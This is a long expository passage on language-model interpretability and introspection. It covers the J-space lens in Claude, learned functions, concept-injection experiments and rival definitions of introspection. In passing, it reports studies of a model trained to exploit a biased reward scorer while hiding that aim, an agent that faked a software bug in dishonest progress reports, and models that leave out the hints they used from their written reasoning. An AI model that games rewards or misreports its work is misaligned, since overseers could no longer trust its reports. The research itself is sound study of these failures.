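A second experiment is closer to a learned function because it involves a number that the model computes. To continue a text whose lines are roughly equal in length, a model has to track the number of characters so it knows where to break each line. While Claude continued one such passage, the lens showed no numbers. When Claude was asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. Replacing every number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The pattern held across eleven passages.

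So a model can use a quantity correctly and report it correctly, yet rely on different internal states for the use and the report. This is the two-state hypothesis from the Functions task, observed in a skill Claude had practised on a huge amount of text. The two states probably share a source, since both are accurate for the same line, but changing the state behind the report does not by itself change the behaviour.

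Removing the J-space altogether harmed some tasks much more than others. At each position, over a range of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In tests on 14 tasks, Claude still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and copied answers out of passages about as well as before. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and its accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero under the strongest version of the removal. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

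Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survived as automatic, but concede that they can't predict in advance which tasks will survive. For example, multiple-choice questions about facts survived, but free-form trivia answers did not.

### Operations as well as things

Unlike a country or an animal, a hidden function is an operation. The best evidence on operations comes from the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=". In the later layers the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in the order the calculation requires. It also showed "doubled", as if the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. When the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the answer changed to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

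Swapping out the intermediate results shows that later steps operate on them. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, since 63 + 7 = 70. Replacing 21 with the same number made 133 much more likely, since 63 × 2 + 7 = 133.

For the additions, by contrast, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Swapping the final 7 raised the probability of the matching answer but did not make it the model's first choice. Unlike doubling, adding seven has no single English word, so the model may have a representation of it that the lens can't match to a word.

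A rule for making choices can also appear in the J-space. In two prompts, Claude had chosen A and had to decide whether to choose it again, after learning that the outcome made it happy in one prompt and sad in the other. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. Swapping these J-space contents between the prompts reversed both choices.

### What this could mean for a learned function

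The argument that fine-tuning ties a codename to a concept the model already has depends on a state that later layers can use for many purposes. The J-space could be that state. If the codename for 3*x* activated a representation of tripling there, that one change from training would explain why the model can define the function, invert it and compose it with others. This is an inference from how Claude treats familiar concepts, because Gurnee and colleagues did not test a codename whose meaning a model had learned through fine-tuning.

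Their lens could be used for such a test on any open model, since they released the code. After fine-tuning a model on the 19 functions, a researcher could average the activations at the codenames for 3*x* and 4*x*, find the J-space component of each average, and exchange the two components while the model answers questions about 3*x*. If everything reads the same representation, all four answers should change:

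| Question about the codename for 3*x* | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Output for 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Definition | `lambda x: 3 * x` | `lambda x: 4 * x` |
| Input that gives 60 | 20 | 15 |
| *x* + 14 applied to the output for 10 | 44 | 54 |

If the definition changed but the output stayed at 60, the function would resemble the line lengths, where the model produces trained outputs without using the J-space. This is plausible, because the model is trained only on the outputs. Exchanging the remainders instead, while holding the J-space components fixed, would show what the rest of the activation contributes.

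Wang and colleagues' steering vector for 3*x* + 2 shows that a single change at the codename can support both the function's outputs and descriptions of it. It doesn't show whether the two share a representation in the middle layers or separate before then. Answering that would require looking at the activations the vector produces in later layers, because it entered Gemma at layer 2, well before the depth at which the lens became readable in Claude.

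The lens can pick up at least some effects of fine-tuning that the logit lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to please a biased scoring system and to hide this aim, much like the model that never stated its goal even with an introspection adapter. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even on a question like "What is 17 times 23?", but never in that of a comparison model. The logit lens found neither word. This case is only loosely similar to learning a function, because the model had learned specific beliefs about reward systems, while the word "triple" appears in none of the Functions programs.

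The strongest evidence that training can link statements to behaviour through the J-space comes from an experiment in the opposite direction, in which training on statements changed behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections about principles such as honesty. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In 27 cases where an agent had faked a software bug, the average dishonesty score of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second test, about deceptive roles, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

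Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this transfer may be a form of out-of-context reasoning. But the fact that training on statements can change a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that training on a function's outputs will let the model define the function, because a model can learn to produce outputs without using the J-space but probably can't learn to write reflections without it.

The weak results on composition also count against a simple version of the idea, in which learned functions are stored in a format that every later process can read. If GPT-3.5 had stored its 19 functions that way, applying one to another's output should have been easier. The function might be available while the intermediate number is not, which would fit the failed swaps of number words but not the successful swaps of 21 and 42.

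### Rules that no single word names

The lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Blackmail" showed up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". This limit matters for functions because many lack a short name. "Triple" names 3*x*, and "previous" or "decrement" comes close to *x* − 1, but no common word means *x* + 5. Models could also define *x* + 883, which has no common word either, so the lack of a word may not explain why GPT-3.5 succeeded with *x* − 1 and failed with *x* + 5.

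A list of words also leaves out how the concepts fit together. The functions 3*x* + 2 and 2*x* + 3 could both produce the list "three, two, times, plus". If a model can write the right formula, the missing structure must be somewhere that the lens doesn't show.

Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it without using it. The word's vector is the average activation at the end of these passages, corrected for what they all have in common. Swapping the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for the first tokens of their names did not. The same method might produce a vector for "multiply by three and add two". But in early layers this lens sometimes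 shows the model's final answer, so it could show a definition that the model is about to write instead of the representation that the definition comes from.

### Whether the J-space is one system

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory. In that theory, the brain has many specialised processors, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, responded to the Claude results in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They welcomed the results as a testable version of the theory but listed several differences from the brain. For instance, a transformer has no feedback loops within a forward pass, and 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind.

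The figure of 25 is a count of words, many of which describe the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the first draft had not shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model, they mostly settled on one country or the other.

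If codenames behave like this, the argument that fine-tuning links them to old concepts by small steps needs a qualification. Small moves towards "divide by three" might change little until they cross a threshold, and training would get only a weak signal before then. A codename also could not easily represent an equal mixture of Ankara and Istanbul, so it would come to represent one or the other.

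They also discuss arithmetic, where earlier work by the same Anthropic group found that a model's account of how it adds two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A correct definition of `f` doesn't require such an account, because `x // 3` specifies which function the model computes but not how it computes it.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible, but are less sure that these form one system. The lens selects vectors for their influence on later words, so it could collect many influential states that work through unrelated mechanisms. One piece of evidence for a common mechanism is a small group of attention heads that mostly carry J-space content between positions. Butlin and colleagues find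 this inconclusive because the heads' scores are averages and the heads might carry only parts of the J-space.

One successful swap would prove more about a learned function if the J-space is a single system than if it is a collection of separately useful states. In a single system, a codename that enters the J-space should become available for definitions, inversion and composition together. Otherwise, each ability needs its own test.

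### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

Natural-language autoencoders offer a way around single words by describing an activation in full sentences. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short English text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector *ĥ*. The training minimises the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, and a common measure of success is

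1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. Versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this score can be high when a text identifies the right state, even if the text is wrong about what the state does. Suppose a description reads "a state about multiplying by three, which the model uses to write definitions". The reconstructor may need only the words about multiplying by three. If the model used the state only to compute outputs, the rest of the description would be false, but the score might hardly change.

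The developers' own tests give this objection some support. They removed single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, but false claims on the right subject mattered more than those on an unrelated one. False claims that are close to the truth evidently still raise the score somewhat. The share of invented details also stayed flat during training, although it should have fallen if false claims lowered the score.

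Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and steering the model with the resulting difference made it end a rhyme on "mouse" about half the time, which supports the method. Šekrst and Geld accept that the wording picks out a state with real effects, but they point out that the evidence for this came from the steering, not the reconstruction score.

Such descriptions are unusually well suited to studying hidden functions, because the researchers already know which function the model learned. If the function is division by three, they could see at once whether a description of the codename's activation mentions it. This check alone would not show whether the model's outputs, its definitions or both depend on the activation.

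### States that may match no human concept

Every method so far assumes that a suitable description exists. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model might also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They are interested in *X* = *M* \ *H*, where *M* is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* is the part of *M* that people can interpret.

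Part of their case is a counting argument. We could list every finite description in order of length, so there are only countably many. A property of the model's internal state is a set of possible states, and if there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many such sets. Most properties would then have no finite description. Real computers have finitely many states, so every property has a description in principle, but nearly all of these descriptions are far too long to use.

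Almost none of the functions themselves can also be defined as briefly as `lambda x: x // 3`. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁵⁴ ways to assign each whole number from −99 to 98 an output in the same range, but fewer than 10⁴⁰ strings of up to 20 ordinary keyboard characters. This doesn't mean that models tend to learn functions without short definitions, since a function with no pattern can be learned only as a table of values. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the count covers possible properties and that experiments have to show which ones a model uses.

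They propose looking for a state that researchers can find repeatedly, that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, and that keeps resisting interpretation. It is hard to tell a concept that people lack from one that the available tools can't read. With only the logit lens, researchers would have seen Gemma's trained vectors as promising candidates for concepts that people lack, even though one of them represented the familiar function 3*x* + 2.

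## What a correct definition does not show

If a model writes `lambda x: 3 * x + 2` and the code passes the test, the model has stated which function it learned. The definition alone does not show that the model knows how it computes the function, or that it found the definition by examining its own internal states.

### The rule and the procedure

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and many procedures can produce the same pairing. For example, we can triple 19 by computing 19 + 19 + 19, or by tripling 20 and subtracting 3.

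In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a case in which a model's procedure differed from its own account of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Two paths ran in parallel inside the model. One combined rough sizes, "something near 36" and "something near 60", to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of 92. This method gives the right answer whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5.

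When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, and it gives 95, but the traced paths contain no such step.

Claude can add correctly and still describe its method wrongly because it learned to do the two separately. People have written many explanations of addition that use carrying, and a model that learns to predict such text learns to explain addition that way. Training to predict sums rewards any procedure that gets the digits right, and nothing in training forces the explanation to match that procedure.

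There is also evidence that Claude uses the last-digit path. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. However, the method traces the computation through a separately trained approximation of parts of the model, and Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that findings from such an approximation may not exactly match what the model does.

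Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers on a spiral, and proposed that they add by a "Clock" method, like turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, 36 is six-tenths of a turn and 59 is nine-tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, so the hand ends at 5, the last digit of 95. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models process numbers digit by digit, and describes a rival account in which many neurons each apply a small rule, such as whether the result is divisible by 5. Some of these accounts may describe the same computation in different terms. Whichever account is right, `a + b` correctly defines what the models compute.

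For a learned function such as *x* + 14, the definition is therefore a poor guide to the model's mistakes. If the model carried digits, its errors would tend to come from missed carries, which make the answer 10 too small. If it used parallel paths, a bad estimate could make the answer 10 too small or 10 too large. The definition also doesn't show which inputs the model handles reliably. Python computes `x * 1.75` correctly for any ordinary number, but the fine-tuned model that learned this function made many errors outside the training range.

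### Asking for the procedure

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why we shouldn't assume that a model's account of its procedure is accurate. The model produces the explanation in a new computation, which starts from the question and the answer it has already given. That computation can construct a plausible route to the answer without using whatever originally produced the answer. If the explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, we can't tell from the transcript whether the new computation never used that influence or used it without naming it.

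Models often fail to mention information they used to reach an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

Training may help models describe their own representations and mechanisms. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can learn to do this, and is one of several studies that found they do it better than explainers built from other models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think this advantage follows simply from how the models are built. A model already works in its own internal format, while another model has to translate that format before explaining it. This is a fair objection to calling the result introspection, but the source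 of the advantage doesn't matter to someone who only wants accurate explanations.

People also often give confident but wrong explanations of their own choices, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. Šekrst and Geld add that people may be able to report the information they were thinking about even without access to the process that used it. A model that defines `f` correctly but misdescribes its own arithmetic would be in much the same position.

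### Predicting oneself

In an early experiment, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using records of that behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records didn't reveal.

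But the model could have done so without observing itself. A model asked whether its answer to some question would be an even number could work out the answer and check. Binder and colleagues recognised this possibility and called it self-simulation. It depends on the model's own internals but doesn't require the model to represent them.

Later results were mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that the effect had needed fine-tuning. It compares models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were also no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random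 their output is, than that of other models.

### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model notices direct changes to its internal state. Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 words, using the same kind of subtraction as Gurnee and colleagues, and told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network. Lindsey then added one of these vectors to the model's activations in some trials and asked the model what it detected.

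Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when concept vectors were injected at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so the true rate is probably below 3 percent. The vectors didn't increase its yes answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make it say yes.

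The ability was fragile. When Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model denied noticing anything in one reply and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only two of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

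In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it, without asking explicitly about its thoughts. The model normally apologised and called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model more often claimed that the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text. The invented reasons also show that a report can depend on an internal state and still be partly made up.

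Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes were different. That state must influence the report internally, so the model can't just infer the state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from a metacognitive representation, a state that represents something about another state, such as "I am having a thought about bread". Lindsey did not directly demonstrate that this last requirement was met.

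Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, presents the findings as a limited, functional kind of introspection. "Functional" refers to what the ability does, and leaves open whether it resembles human introspection or involves experience. This weaker notion is useful in practice. If a model's reports change when its internal states change, developers can use the reports to investigate its behaviour, provided they check them in other ways. Similarly, a metal strip that bends with temperature is useful in a thermostat whether or not we say that it represents temperature.

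### Stricter conditions

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a stronger sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that the report depend on internal states beyond what the input alone reveals. Second-order computation requires that the report come from a representation about another representation.

They illustrate the second condition with a simple detector. Suppose injecting a concept makes an activation vector unusually long, and a rule in the network outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds some length. The reports would be accurate, and the internal state would cause them. But the rule would respond to length and would not have to represent the activations as activations. Every layer of a transformer takes internal states as its input, so using such a state can't be enough to meet the condition.

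Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. In one, researchers fitted a direction in the activations to moral judgements about short statements, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her, and used it to label the statements. Llama 3.1 8B could predict the labels of new statements from examples. But when Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral judgements before fitting the direction, the model did little better than if it had always given the most common label. The new direction was still a property of the model's activations, so a model that could observe its activations should have been able to learn it. The model may have predicted the original labels just by recognising bad behaviour.

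In the other, a model read a false statement, for example that a man who worked in Paris had worked in London. Researchers measured how strongly the remembered answer and the contradicting one appeared in its activations, and sorted each measurement into three levels. The model then had to predict the levels from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on nothing but the input embeddings of the two competing answers. It did better than the model in every case:

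| Level to predict (guessing gives 0.33) | Llama 3 70B | Classifier | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Contradicting answer | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The comparison is uneven, because each classifier learned from about 450 cases and the models had only 30 examples in the prompt. The comparison shows that a predictor can do this well without seeing the activations, but not how the models made their predictions.

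### When the prompt alone suggests the concept

Concept injection is a stronger test of privileged access because the text is the same with and without an injection. But Singh and colleagues noticed that, in Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so a model that detected only the unusual state could pass. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with sushi or apples.

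The table gives the share of trials that two models classified as injections when their only other option was that nothing had happened:

| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Injected a concept | 10.9% | 35.8% |
| Suggested a concept in the prompt | 48.5% | 32.9% |

Gemma was over four times as likely to report an injection when the prompt suggested the concept as when the concept was actually injected. The models had no option for reporting a manipulated prompt in these trials, so "injection" may have been the nearest available answer. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran trials with a third option for manipulation through the prompt. They conclude that the models still could not reliably tell injection from manipulation through the prompt.

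For Llama 3.1 70B, the conclusion is a little too strong. With one wording of the question, the model reported an injection in 40 percent of real injection trials, but in only 17 percent of trials with a suggestive prompt. This gap is partly because the prompts were less noticeable, and the model often said that nothing had happened. Among trials in which it reported some manipulation, it chose "injection" 52 percent of the time after real injections and 38 percent after suggestive prompts. The model seems to have a weak ability to distinguish the two, though results varied considerably between concepts.

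Qwen2.5 72B detected no injections in the version with two options, so we can learn little from its failure to distinguish them. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test Opus 4.1, because researchers outside Anthropic can't access its activations. Their results therefore show that Lindsey's original design can't separate the two explanations, but don't settle which one is true of Claude.

### Whether detecting a change is enough

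Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual state can be introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. They gave models a list of ten tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one had been changed. Guessing among the positions would be right 10 percent of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3 4B was right 54 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44 percent and Gemma 3 12B 66 percent. These figures are for concepts chosen because the models had located them well in earlier trials. Llama also often reported a change when there was none, and did so in 87 percent of such trials when the labels were shuffled digits.

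Detecting only a vector's length can't explain these results, because the models did worse than chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same length. Putting the concept's word in the list without injecting anything didn't produce accurate reports either. This only partly answers the objection about suggestive prompts, because listing a word is a milder intervention than telling a model that it is obsessed with something.

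Zou and colleagues also found that different attention heads contribute to different parts of the report. One group influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers restored the first group to its normal activity, the model tended to report no change, even though the later heads still carried information about the position. This explains how the model produces the report, but it doesn't establish that any of these heads represents "a change in my activations" rather than "something odd here".

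For a learned function, the content of the report matters more than detection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models often detect an injected concept without identifying it, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that reports can carry some information about which concept was injected, up to 1.66 bits for nine concepts. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. In either case, a mechanism that mainly detects oddity couldn't produce `x // 3`, because the codename's state must supply the definition's content. That state is also a normal product of the fine-tuned weights, so there may be nothing odd about it to detect.

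### Reports that share a cause with behaviour

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) count a self-report as introspection if it is accurate and arises from the process it describes, a definition between the functional and the strict ones. To study this, they trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of invented characters with hidden numerical preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o.

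A 32-billion-parameter model learned to make choices that matched hidden preferences before it could describe those preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. The adapter layers that mattered for both tasks were then about five or six layers earlier in the model than they had been at step 1,000.

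A 14-billion-parameter model never learned to report accurately when the researchers trained adapters in all 40 layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The failure with all 40 resembles Gemma's failure to define functions with adapters in every layer. The improvement with fewer layers supports the suggestion that training late layers can teach a model to answer correctly without enabling it to report what it learned.

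The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports, and compared the two patterns by cosine similarity. They did this for 32 characters, using one model with accurate reports and one with inaccurate reports for each. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49.

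This is some of the best evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the behaviour they describe, as the one-state hypothesis predicts. An important weakness is that all 32 accurate reporters were built on the model from step 3,000 and all 32 inaccurate ones on the model from step 1,000, so the measure could be detecting some other difference between those two models. Even with a similarity of 0.34, how a model chooses and how it reports could still differ greatly.

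### Applying the conditions to the learned function

A prompt that asks what `rkadzu` computes doesn't contain the answer. The model has to use internal states that depend on its fine-tuning, so the definition meets the condition of privileged access relative to somebody who sees only the prompt. But anyone with the training data could infer the same rule, and so could anyone allowed to ask the model for outputs. If *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, then

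*b* = *f*(0) and *a* = *f*(1) − *f*(0)

For 3*x* + 2, the outputs at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 are 2 and 5, so a rule of the form *ax* + *b* must have *b* = 2 and *a* = 3. A few more outputs would check that the rule has this form. This matters because Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, which Lindsey discusses, requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Writing out a definition takes the model perhaps ten forward passes, and an outsider could obtain several outputs with that much computation. Since GPT-3.5 was poor at defining functions of this form, the outsider would usually do better.

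The condition of second-order computation is a bigger obstacle. "What does `f` compute?" is a question about `f`, just as "What is the capital of France?" is a question about France. To answer it, the model needs a state that represents division by three, but not a second state that represents the first. Asking "What do you think `f` computes?" would change little, because the model could still answer only the question about `f` and add "I think".

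The question "Which option do you tend to choose?" is about the model, so whether "the risky one" is a true answer depends on the model's dispositions, not on facts about lotteries. A test of second-order computation needs such a question, but a correct answer isn't enough to show that the model does this computation, because a concept of risk active in the model could produce the same answer.

The two kinds of question have different answers when a model gets its function wrong. For the model that learned 1.75*x* imperfectly, the training data imply what `f` computes, but not which inputs the model gets wrong. Researchers could ask the model to predict its own errors without showing it its outputs. They could then compare its predictions with those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model did better, it would be using information about itself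 that isn't in the training data or those records. It could still be simulating its own answers, as in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, so the result wouldn't show whether it meets the strict condition.

The verdict on the original task depends on the definition:

| Who proposed it | What introspection requires | Whether defining `f` qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Access to facts about oneself that don't follow from the training data | No, because the rule follows from the data |
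| Song and colleagues | Greater reliability than any equally cheap method open to an outsider | No, because a few outputs reveal the rule |
| Atkinson and colleagues | An accurate self-report that arises from the process it describes | Only if we treat the definition as a report on the model's behaviour, and the two share a cause |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, internality and a metacognitive representation | Not shown; it could meet the first three if we treat it as a report of an internal state |
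| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and second-order computation | No evidence of second-order computation |

The definition by Atkinson and colleagues is the most favourable, and Gemma's steering vector is some evidence that a function's outputs and its definition can share a cause. But even under Atkinson and colleagues' definition, we have to treat a statement about `f` as a statement about the model. On its ordinary reading, `x // 3` is a correct answer about a function. The model draws that answer from what it learned in training and can give it without representing anything about itself.
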